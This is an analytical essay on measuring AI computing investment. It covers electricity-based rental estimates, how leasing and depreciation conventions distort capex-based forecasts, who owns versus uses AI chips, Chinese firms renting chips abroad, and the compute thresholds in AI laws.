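Korinek and McKelvey avoid most of these problems in *Measuring the AI Economy* by starting from electricity use instead of company accounts. They convert the electricity into chip-hours using each chip type's power rating and share of the stock, then multiply each type's hours by a rental price for that type.

Power capacity can be converted roughly into the value of a year's computing. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 700 watts. In its work on AI power use, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, then by a factor for cooling and other losses in the building. That second factor averaged 1.14 at specialised AI sites in 2023. Each H100 therefore takes about 1.45 kilowatts, so one gigawatt would run about 690,000 of them, supplying 6 billion chip-hours a year. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is worth $12 billion.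 The reported terms of the OpenAI contract work out at about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, so the method gives a sensible order of magnitude. The result is sensitive to the overheads, since using 1.43, the average building factor for all American data centres, would cut the number of chips by a fifth.

Korinek and McKelvey's results for the United States are:

| Year | Rental value of AI computing | Growth | Computing power, in H100 equivalents | Growth |
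|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37bn | | 1.1 million | |
| 2024 | $90bn | 145% | 3.4 million | 212% |
| 2025 | $219bn | 142% | 10.7 million | 214% |

The dollar figures are what the computing would have cost to rent, even if nobody rented it, so Google's use of its own chips counts as though Google had rented them. In the running example, the servers would contribute the same amount each year whether the developer bought them, leased them or paid for a service, so the accounting treatment has no effect. Outsiders see no payment when a company runs its own models on its own machines. Counting this in-house use probably explains much of the gap between the $219 billion and the $72 billion that Bontadini and colleagues estimate AI software, models and cloud services earned worldwide in 2025.

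The rental prices are the weakest part of the estimate. Korinek and McKelvey keep the price of each chip type constant from year to year. They use the lowest contract rate they can find, since large customers usually buy through long private contracts. The low rate is sensible because list prices would make the example's rent roughly six times as high and would inflate a national total too.

The assumption of constant prices is harder to defend. If half of the 2025 total came from chip types already in use in 2024, and their rents had fallen by 20%, spending in 2025 would be about $197 billion, and growth would be 118% instead of 142%. More recently, rents may have risen. 龙玥 reports that Oracle renewed or resold every GPU whose contract expired in the quarter to August 2026 at 20% above the original price, though most were at least four years old. Extending the same method to 2026 at the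 old prices would probably understate spending.

The average price of computing still falls in their figures because newer chips do more work per dollar. Dividing spending by computing power gives about $34,000 a year for one H100's worth of computing in 2023 and $20,000 in 2025.

### The check against chip sales

To test the electricity method, Korinek and McKelvey make a second estimate from Epoch AI's data on worldwide sales by the leading chip makers. They add each quarter's chips to a running stock, assume that companies use the chips at a constant rate, and estimate the value of the computing. By this estimate, worldwide spending grew by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. They consider the two estimates consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage, and call the comparison an informal validation.

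The match is fairly good for 2025 and poor for 2024. Over the two years, spending rose about tenfold worldwide and sixfold in the United States. If both figures are right, the American share of AI computing fell by more than two fifths, for instance from 75% to 43%. That seems too large a fall for a period in which American companies led the build-out. More likely, the running stock misses chips sold before the data begin, so it starts too low and then grows too fast. The check supports the claim that spending more than doubled each year, but it doesn't show whether 142% is more accurate than 166%.

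### Why their growth rate exceeds that of capex

Hyperscalers' capex grew by about a third a year on average from 2020 to 2025, and analysts expect growth of a little over 80% in 2026. Korinek and McKelvey's estimated growth rate of more than 140% is higher because it covers only AI chips, while capex also includes warehouses, offices and ordinary servers, which have grown more slowly.

The rental value also depends on the whole stock of chips, which grows faster than purchases in its early years. Suppose companies start with no chips and buy $10 billion worth in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $40 billion in the third. Purchases double each year, but the stock goes from $10 billion to $30 billion to $70 billion, growing 200% and then 133%. If purchases kept doubling, the stock's growth would fall towards 100%. A forecaster who mistook the stock's early growth for growth in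 purchases would therefore expect far too many chips.

### What each figure is good for

| Question | Figure to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI equipment did the world buy this year? | Server makers' sales | Doesn't show who uses the equipment |
| How much is one company adding? | Its capex plus its new leases | Includes assets that aren't for AI |
| How much computing does a developer rent? | Its computing bill | Moves with prices as well as use |
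| How much may arrive in the next few years? | Commitments on one side of the contracts, divided by year | Deals can shrink or slip |
| How much AI computing is running in a country? | Korinek and McKelvey's estimates | Relies on projected electricity use |

Their estimates can't show which company is doing the computing, and they can't replace a measure of income. For income, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* that "AI GDP" was about $250 billion in 2025. That figure already includes most of the $219 billion, so the two shouldn't be added. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of the computing goes to training and research, treat it as investment, and count it at its rental value of $110 billion. They mark up the other half by 50% to estimate that AI services earn $164 billion, then subtract about $23 billion from the total for electricity and staff.

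The H100 equivalents are a better guide to computing power than any of the dollar figures, but they probably understate the improvement. They compare chips by how many calculations they can do, which leaves out gains in memory and in the connections between chips.

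## How far the conventions bias forecasts

Electricity use and chip sales measure computing power that already exists. To look a few years ahead, most forecasters start from capex, because companies publish it every quarter and usually give guidance for the coming year. The reasoning goes like this:

- capex rises and falls with the AI computing power that companies add;
- capex will go on growing at about its recent rate;
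- so the computing power that companies add will grow at that rate too.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, which forecasters often leave unstated: that a dollar buys the same amount of computing power every year.

### How leasing changes measured growth

Suppose that a company's true investment, including the capacity it leases, is I in one year and grows by a rate g in the next. A share s of it falls outside capex because the company leases it. If that share is s₀ in the first year and s₁ in the second, capex is (1 − s₀) × I and then (1 − s₁) × (1 + g) × I. Dividing the second sum by the first removes I and leaves:

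measured growth = (1 + g) × (1 − s₁) ÷ (1 − s₀) − 1

If true investment grows 60% and the leased share rises from 10% to 25%, capex grows 33% (1.6 × 0.75 ÷ 0.9 − 1).

| Leased share, first year | Leased share, second year | True growth | Growth in capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 25% | 60% | 33% |
| 25% | 10% | 60% | 92% |

A company that always leases a quarter of its capacity reports capex a quarter below its true investment, but its capex grows at the same rate as that investment. Capex growth is distorted only when the leased share changes. If true investment grows 60% a year and the leased share rises from 10% to 25% in one year, capex grows only 33% that year. If the share then stays at 25%, capex goes back to growing at 60%, from a level one sixth lower than it would have reached at the old share. Treating the 33% as a trend is the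 serious mistake, because a three-year forecast would then multiply investment by 2.4 instead of 4.1.

Finance leases can briefly cause the opposite error at companies that, like Microsoft, count the whole value of a lease in capex when it begins. Suppose the cloud company in the running example buys $10 billion of servers every quarter, and in one quarter it also starts the $3.4 billion finance lease on the building. Its capex rises 34% to $13.4 billion, then falls 25% back to $10 billion, although its server purchases stay the same. A forecaster who annualized the 34% rise would get growth of more than 200%.

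Counting finance leases has changed measured growth much less for the industry than for single quarters at Microsoft. The research group Epoch AI added up cash purchases and new finance leases from the five hyperscalers' filings and found that the total grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. It found that cash purchases alone grew about 70% a year over a period one quarter longer.

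Both series leave out operating leases, which could matter more from 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capex at $777 billion in 2026 and the analyst consensus for 2027 at about $1.1 trillion, a 42% increase. In November 2026 the hyperscalers had $1.3 trillion of signed leases that had not yet begun. If a quarter of them begin in 2027, and discounting reduces their value by 40%, they will add about $195 billion of leased capacity, or 15% of total investment that year. If leases made up 5% of the total in 2026, total investment would grow by 58%, and a forecast based on capex alone would understate growth by 16 percentage points.

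The starting dates in that sum are a guess. Most of the leases seem to be for buildings, so the error mainly affects estimates of construction, but it can also mislead someone who is counting chips. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on servers and $40 billion on buildings, then raises both by 60% but leases half of the new buildings. Its capex rises by only 28%, to $128 billion. A forecaster who assumes that servers are still 60% of capex will estimate server spending at $77 billion instead of the actual $96 billion.

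The share of capex spent on servers should therefore rise as leasing spreads. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* forecasts this shift towards short-lived assets, partly because leasing data centres reduces cash capex. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 60% in 2025.

Spending unrelated to AI can instead bias forecasts upward. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon's capex in the same quarter was 118% higher than a year earlier, while capex at its cloud division rose 102%. The cloud division includes the AI data centres, so extrapolating from total capex would exaggerate the growth of Amazon's computing power.

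### From dollars to computing power

If spending on servers rises 60% and the price of a given amount of computing rises 25%, the computing power purchased grows by 28% (1.6 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28), less than half as fast as the spending.

Some prices rose in 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits next to the processor, and manufacturers can't make enough of it. FactSet cites rising component prices, especially for memory, as one reason hyperscalers' spending on processors and servers will roughly double this year. The shortage has also raised the price of memory in storage and network equipment.

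Dividing spending by the price of a chip mismeasures computing power, because chips keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid its suppliers about $2,700 for each v5e, an AI chip it designs itself, and about $4,100 for each later v6e. The v6e costs about 50% more but does about 4.7 times as much computing, so the cost of a given amount of computing fell by two thirds. Computing power per chip also rose, though by less, between the second and third quarters of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number of Google chips Broadcom shipped rose about 65% over that period, while their total computing power doubled.

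Baker cites a 13.1% rise in computer prices, taken from an official index that is meant to hold quality constant. Dividing spending by that index therefore already adjusts for better machines, so multiplying the result by the newer chips' performance would count the improvement twice.

Measuring the chips directly avoids the choice of price:

| Measure | Period | Growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash capex | 2023 to early 2026 | 1.7 times |
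| Cash capex plus new finance leases | 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Total AI computing capacity | Latest year | 2.6 times |
| Largest single AI data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times |

All five rows come from Epoch AI. The last is derived from its estimate that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months, which reflects companies concentrating their chips as well as buying more.

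Chip computing has grown 2.5-fold a year and capex 1.72-fold, which suggests that each dollar of capex bought about 45% more computing every year, though the periods don't match exactly. Part of that gain, about 9% a year by FactSet's figures, comes from the rising share of capex that goes to processors and servers. Without it, the gain is about a third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months while their hardware cost doubled every year, or about 26% more computing per dollar each year. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025 imply 30%. These estimates have different faults but roughly agree, so a gain of a quarter to a third a year is a fair assumption.

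Computing power per dollar still seems to be improving despite higher memory prices. If spending on servers doubles in 2026 and the computing power of the chips sold rises 2.5 times, a dollar buys about a quarter more computing power than in 2025. The comparison is loose because FactSet's spending figure includes ordinary servers and Epoch AI counts chips sold worldwide.

Over three years, growth of 72% a year multiplies capex by about five, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies chip computing by nearly 16. A forecaster who used the capex growth rate to project chip computing would therefore be two thirds too low. Extrapolating from a rise in the leased share, as in the 33% example, gives a forecast about 42% too low.

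Capex has been a better guide to physical capacity. Synergy Research, quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive, found that hyperscale capex nearly tripled over the three years to late 2025, while the data-centre capacity added each quarter rose by 170%, a similar increase. The chips in those data centres also got faster.

Forecasters can also go wrong by extrapolating chip sales. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Growth over the latest year was a factor of 2.6, so extending the old rate by one year would have overestimated capacity by about a quarter. Epoch AI attributes the earlier pace to a surge in 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold. It also warns of a possible lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had started shipping but had produced no recognised revenue by the end of July. Estimates based on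 chip makers' revenue also have timing problems.

Measured growth in computing power depends on how the term is defined. Epoch AI found that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its basic computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, a far larger difference than any leasing convention produces.

### Useful lives and the Burry dispute

The most prominent argument about AI accounting is over depreciation. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages featured in *The Big Short*, estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, he thinks the hardware's economic life is closer to two or three years, while the big cloud companies spread its cost over four to six. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that this would inflate Oracle's profits by 26.9%.

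The running example shows what is at stake. The cloud company earns $2.3 billion a year for servers that cost $10 billion:

| Assumed life | Depreciation a year | Profit on the servers, each of the first three years | Capex | Server racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $3.3bn | −$1.0bn | $10bn | 2,000 |
| Five years | $2.0bn | $0.3bn | $10bn | 2,000 |
| Six years | $1.7bn | $0.6bn | $10bn | 2,000 |

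The assumed useful life turns a reported loss into a profit even though the equipment is the same. If the servers last five years, the three-year schedule shifts reported profit into years four and five, when no depreciation is left to charge.

SemiWiki reports that Nvidia wrote a memo disputing Burry's claims about useful lives. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

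*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) provides some evidence on chip lifespans. Google's cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. At one American supercomputing centre, operators replaced 0.36% of A100 chips and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only two failed cards, but a much-quoted failure rate of 9% is less reliable still, because it comes from interruptions to a Meta training run, most of which a restart would have fixed.

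According to Fortune (2026), an analyst named Brightman argues that hardware becomes obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its costs, even if it still works, and that this happens well before five or six years. So far, however, FactSet finds that rents and resale prices are holding up for the A100 and H100, which are three to six years old, though it attributes this partly to today's scarcity. A six-year useful life looks defensible while computing is scarce, but it is untested in a glut.

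Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, criticizes the mechanics of depreciation but is not persuaded that the assumed lives are unreasonable. US rules don't require companies to split an asset into parts with different lives. And when a company changes an estimate, it leaves past charges unchanged and spreads the remaining cost over the years left in the new life. Suppose the cloud company extends its servers' life from five years to six after two years of use. It has $6 billion left to charge over four years, or $1.5 billion a year. That is less than it would have charged each year if it had used either a five-year or a six-year life from the start.

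Such changes have been frequent. The table draws on Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* and, for Alphabet, on TechRadar.

| Company | Year | Change in assumed server life | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2022 | Four years to five | −$3.6bn |
| Alphabet | 2023 | Extended to six years | −$3.9bn |
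| Amazon | 2024 | Five years to six | −$3.2bn |
| Amazon | 2025 | Six years to five, for some servers | +$1.4bn |
| Meta | 2025 | Five years to five and a half | −$2.9bn |

In January 2025 Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened the life it assumes for some of its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Unless the two companies use their servers very differently, at least one of these estimates is probably wrong. The changes affected reported depreciation but not the number of chips either company had.

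Assumed useful lives can still affect a forecast indirectly. An analyst might estimate how much equipment a company has by multiplying its yearly depreciation by the assumed life. Before the change in the example, this gives the correct figure of $10 billion ($2 billion × 5). Afterwards it gives $9 billion ($1.5 billion × 6). An analyst who missed the announcement would still multiply by 5, get $7.5 billion, and conclude that the company no longer had a quarter of its servers. Longer lives can also turn finance leases into operating leases, as with Microsoft's buildings, and this lowers capex.

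Forecasters also use chips' useful lives to estimate how many old chips are still running. The life they choose makes little difference while sales are growing quickly. If the computing power sold each year is 2.5 times that of the year before, chips more than three years old account for only 1 ÷ 2.5³, or 6%, of all the computing power ever sold. Retiring every chip after three years instead of six would therefore cut the working stock by about 6%.

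If growth fell to 30% a year and stayed there, the estimated stock of chips would be 31% smaller assuming they last three years instead of six. Burry's question about how long chips last would then matter to people counting chips as well as to shareholders.

Companies could settle much of this debate by publishing the ages of their chips. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, had to reconstruct the makeup of Meta's chip fleet from public statements. He chose Meta because it had said more about its chips than its rivals had and did not rent computing to outsiders. He warns that old chips that still work don't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays off.

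### What forecasters expected and what happened

Wall Street analysts forecast the capex that companies report. Goldman Sachs notes that their average forecast implied growth of roughly 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that in early 2026 the average forecast for the year rose by $127 billion, to $667 billion, during a single round of company results.

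Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extrapolated the past trend in cash purchases plus new finance leases to $770 billion for 2026, but noted that companies and analysts expected slower growth.

| Forecast | Series | Expected | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, start of 2024 | Reported capex | About 20% growth | 56% |
| Analysts, start of 2025 | Reported capex | About 20% growth | 73% |
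| Analysts, start of 2026 | Reported capex | About $540bn | $777bn |
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | Cash capex plus new finance leases | $770bn | A little over $800bn |

The latest figures for the analysts' forecasts come from Vanguard's series. The latest figure for Epoch AI is a rough estimate. Fitzgerald puts combined October guidance for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the quarter to August.

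The companies invested much more than analysts expected, and accounting does not explain the analysts' errors. For true growth of 20% to appear as 56% in 2024, the leased share would have had to fall sharply in one year, for example from 30% to 9%. No such fall happened, and leasing was probably becoming more common.

The forecast error for 2026 was about $237 billion. Analysts' forecasts and Vanguard's series both start from a 2025 total close to the cash figure, so they share a definition, and reclassified leases can't have contributed much to the error. Higher prices contributed more. Of the $380 billion that FactSet expects hyperscalers to spend on processors and servers, about $44 billion would be inflation if equivalent machines cost 13% more than in 2025, and $76 billion if they cost 25% more. Inflation would then account for between a fifth and a third of the error, and larger orders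 for the rest, at least $160 billion.

Goldman's own strategists did only a little better. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 they expected AI spending to beat the average forecast but its growth to begin slowing. Capex at the four largest spenders grew 66% in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and the companies' October guidance implies growth of 73% to 78% in 2026. Accounting hid a small part of this acceleration. The range would have been 77% to 81% without the change to the useful lives of Microsoft's buildings, which cut the company's forecast by about $15 billion.

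Epoch AI's extrapolation missed by perhaps 5%. Both a consistent definition and luck helped, since a trend fitted to less than three years of data can break at any time. The most likely cause of a break is a shortage of cash. By Epoch AI's estimate, the five companies' operating cash flow grows about 23% a year and their cash capex about 70%, so capex overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald finds that free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in that quarter. Borrowing has filled part of the gap, with new debt rising from 9% of capex in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026.

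Companies can also cover a cash shortfall by leasing more, so the leased share would tend to rise just as capex slowed. The growth formula could matter most then, because the first drop in capex growth might look considerably worse than the drop in investment. A forecaster whose estimates had been too low for three years could be too low again.

Some longer forecasts avoid company accounts. Goldman Sachs bases one on projected sales of Nvidia chips, which don't depend on who owns or leases the chips, and adds the cost of buildings and power. The total is about $7.6 trillion of AI investment from 2026 to 2031. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites the yearly path, which rises 16% a year from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Goldman prices every year's chips as if they were Rubin chips at $80,500 each, including a share of the server. Taken literally,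 the forecast implies that yearly purchases of computing power roughly double by 2031. If each dollar instead buys 30% more computing power every year, those purchases would reach nearly eight times their 2026 level by then, for the same spending.

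## Who appears to be scaling computing power

Ranking companies or countries by computing power requires knowing where the chips end up, which a forecast based on Nvidia's sales can leave out. A cluster can be credited to the company that owns the chips, the company that uses them, the investors who paid for the building, or the country where it stands. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Oracle supplies the chips, OpenAI uses them, Crusoe and Blue Owl raised the money for the buildings, and the campus is in the United States.

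The cluster in the running example has 2,000 racks, which would hold 144,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at 72 to a rack. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates each of these chips as equal to 2.53 H100s, so the cluster has about 360,000 H100 equivalents. If a property company owns the building, three rankings look like this:

| Ranking by | Cloud company | AI developer | Property company |
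|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, in H100 equivalents | 360,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips used, in H100 equivalents | 0 | 360,000 | 0 |
| Spending on the building | $0 | $0 | $4bn |

The developer has none of the cluster in the ownership ranking and all of it in the use ranking. Use is the better measure of who can train a leading model this year, because the developer decides what the chips work on. Ownership is a better guide to who will control the chips later. The difference hardly matters under a five-year contract, since the servers will be nearly worn out when it ends. If either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, as with the computing that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, the owner could soon be the user as well.

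### Company rankings

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns AI chips, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five leading AI developers. The next table shows both sets of estimates beside cash capex for 2025, with chips measured in H100 equivalents at the end of that year.

| Company | Cash capex, 2025 | Chips owned | Chips used by its AI developer |
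|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | $91bn | 5.0 million | 1.6 million |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | $70bn | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | $251bn | About 7 million | No estimate |
| OpenAI | Not comparable | Very few | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Not comparable | Very few | 1.2 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Not comparable | Most of what it uses | 0.6 million |

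Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents to the five hyperscalers. Subtracting Alphabet's and Meta's chips leaves 7 million.

Even among the hyperscalers, higher capex doesn't always mean owning more AI computing power. Amazon had the highest capex in 2025, but Google owned the most AI computing power, although its parent, Alphabet, spent 31% less than Amazon. Google designs most of its AI chips itself, and they cost it less than Nvidia's. Amazon's capex also includes warehouses. The capex figures cover only one year, while the companies built up their chips over several.

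The ownership figures aren't a fully independent check on capex either, because Epoch AI estimates how Nvidia's chips divide among the hyperscalers partly from their capex. Epoch AI does correct for some legal arrangements by informally crediting chips to the company that controls them, even if outside investors own part of the site. But when a developer rents from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits the chips to the cloud company, so the developer's ownership figures, like its capex, leave out the chips it rents.

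To estimate how much of Google's computing power DeepMind's models use, Epoch AI starts with the 5.0 million H100 equivalents Google owns and estimates that 3.4 million were installed and running. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use about 35% of that half, mainly to answer business customers, and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of the 3.4 million, or about 1.6 million. Much of the rest goes to outside cloud customers, including Anthropic, and to systems such as the one that chooses advertisements.

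Google's fleet therefore looks almost three times as large as OpenAI's rented fleet when measured by ownership, but the two companies are about level when measured by use. OpenAI's 90% range runs from 1.25 million to 2.2 million and DeepMind's from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, so Epoch AI can't be sure which was ahead.

Meta owned more AI computing power than OpenAI rented, but used about half of it to recommend posts and advertisements. Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capex would support this core business, so treating its $70 billion as investment in training the largest models would misclassify more than half of it. Meta shifted its emphasis towards advanced models later in the year.

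### Which developers are growing fastest

The big cloud companies, or hyperscalers, owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, so by ownership they seem to be growing faster than everyone else. However, the world's total computing power grew roughly threefold over 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that use grew 3.8-fold at DeepMind, 4.5-fold at OpenAI and 5.7-fold at Anthropic. Both trends are real, because the hyperscalers bought chips and rented many of them to OpenAI and Anthropic.

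Anthropic's 5.7-fold growth is the least certain of these figures, because the 2024 and 2025 estimates use different methods. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was spending $3.6 billion a year on cloud computing. At $1.95 an hour, one H100 costs about $17,000 a year, which gives 209,000 H100 equivalents. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI relied mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, or about three quarters of OpenAI's.

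But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, $6.8 billion, was only 42% of OpenAI's. If its computing power was also 42% of OpenAI's, it grew about 3.5-fold, more slowly than OpenAI's. The higher estimate of its computing power is more likely to be right, because Epoch AI puts a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, at 470,000 H100 equivalents, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere. Its bill may have been low because it bought much of its capacity late in the year and uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. Ranking developers by their computing bills would still have put Anthropic much further behind than it probably was.

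Accounting also affects the estimates of computing use. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to their models through cloud companies, but they have recorded these sales differently. Anthropic records all the revenue, pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of such sales through Microsoft and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI follows each company's treatment, so it includes the computing behind these sales in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's. Including it could raise OpenAI's total from 1.7 million to as much as 2.2 million H100 equivalents, which would widen its lead over DeepMind.

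Rental contracts can also change the ranking without any chip purchases. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes SpaceX's decision to rent Anthropic the whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Applied to the figures for the end of 2025, the deal would halve SpaceXAI's computing power and raise Anthropic's by a quarter, but SpaceX's ownership and past capex would stay the same.

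The estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. If chips take three months to install after sale, about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five's share would be about half, though a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. So at least half of the world's AI computing power was probably used by others, and the capex behind it is weak evidence about the race to build the most advanced models.

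### Country rankings

The same cluster can count towards a different country in each of four rankings. Suppose the cloud company in the running example is American, the developer is French, the data centre is in Norway and a fund from the United Arab Emirates owns the building. The developer raises the money for its first year's rent from private investors.

| Measure | Country credited | Sum |
|---|---|---|
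| Capex by company headquarters | United States | $10bn |
| Private investment in AI companies | France | $3.5bn |
| Investment in the national accounts | Norway | $14bn |
| Ownership of the building | United Arab Emirates | $4bn |

Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 ranks countries by private investment in AI, with the United States at $109 billion in 2024 and China at $9.3 billion. It counts money that private AI companies raise, so it leaves out what listed companies such as Alphabet and Alibaba spend from their own cash. The private companies spend much of the money they raise on renting computing power, possibly in another country.

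Counting capex by headquarters assigns all of the five hyperscalers' $412 billion for 2025 to the United States, although some of it paid for data centres abroad. Fortune (2026) reports that China is allocating about $294 billion to build data centres over five years, or roughly $59 billion a year. The American figure is seven times as large, but the two are not directly comparable. The Chinese figure covers one government-led programme inside China, while the American figure covers five companies' spending worldwide, including on warehouses and on servers they rent to foreigners.

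A third way to attribute computing power is by location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China, as of March 2025. By ownership, Epoch AI credits Chinese companies with just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Coverage and timing probably explain most of the gap, since the supercomputer sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world's computing power and Epoch AI finds that China's share has been falling. The difference between location and ownership probably explains less, because Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China.

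### Chinese companies that rent abroad

Neither the ownership figure nor the location figure includes the computing power Chinese companies rent outside China. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally use them by renting time in foreign data centres.

The best-documented large case is in Malaysia. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was to get access to 36,000 Nvidia chips in 500 racks through Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani had previously operated only about $100 million worth. Nvidia had no objection and said the deal was consistent with the rules at the time. Engadget's headline, *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*, names ByteDance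 as the buyer, but the article describes the same arrangement with Aolani, which shows how easily using chips can be confused with buying them.

At 2.53 H100s each, the 36,000 chips equal about 91,000 H100s. Chinese companies owned a little over one million H100 equivalents, so this contract would add about 9% to the computing power available to them. An ownership ranking would credit the cluster to Aolani and show that little-known company's hardware rising 25-fold. Malaysia's national accounts would record the investment, and ByteDance would probably record its payments as rent.

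TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Alibaba, another such customer, was training its latest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. It describes a steady shift abroad after Washington tightened its controls in April 2025. Fortune (2025) describes a Malaysian inquiry into Chinese engineers who reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home. Trade statistics would not record models moved this way.

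The Information reported that ByteDance had been renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use in the United States. Measures based on ownership, location or capex would count those chips as American, even though a Chinese company was using them.

The total computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas is unknown, and the US government had no good figure either. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 5% is therefore best read as a minimum. But even eleven more clusters the size of ByteDance's, which would roughly double Chinese companies' computing power, would bring it to only about 10% of the world total.

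On 12 November 2026, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity before Washington restricted such access. BIS filed a rule restricting it four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

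Sellers seem to be going further than the rule requires. Some have told neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) that they won't supply chips if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). If this continues, the computing power that Chinese companies use could fall sharply in 2027 while China's share in the ownership ranking stays at about 5%.

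### Legal thresholds

Laws on advanced AI also define which companies count as large, using computing operations, revenue and training cost. Accounting choices affect each of these measures differently.

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500m of yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
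| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500m of yearly revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100m | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| US remote-access rule | 12 million units of chip performance | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used a total of more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations AI chips perform. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, and can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher and also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

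If the cluster in the running example ran at a third of its rated speed, it would pass the EU's training-compute threshold in about half a day and California's in under five days. The result is the same whether the developer owns the servers, leases them or pays for a service, and whichever country they are in. Engineers and lawyers can still disagree about which computing counts towards one model's training. The recitals of the EU AI Act include computing used to make synthetic training data, which California's SB 53 doesn't mention. Neither law counts all of a developer's experiments, so two companies with equally large research programmes could report very different totals for their models.

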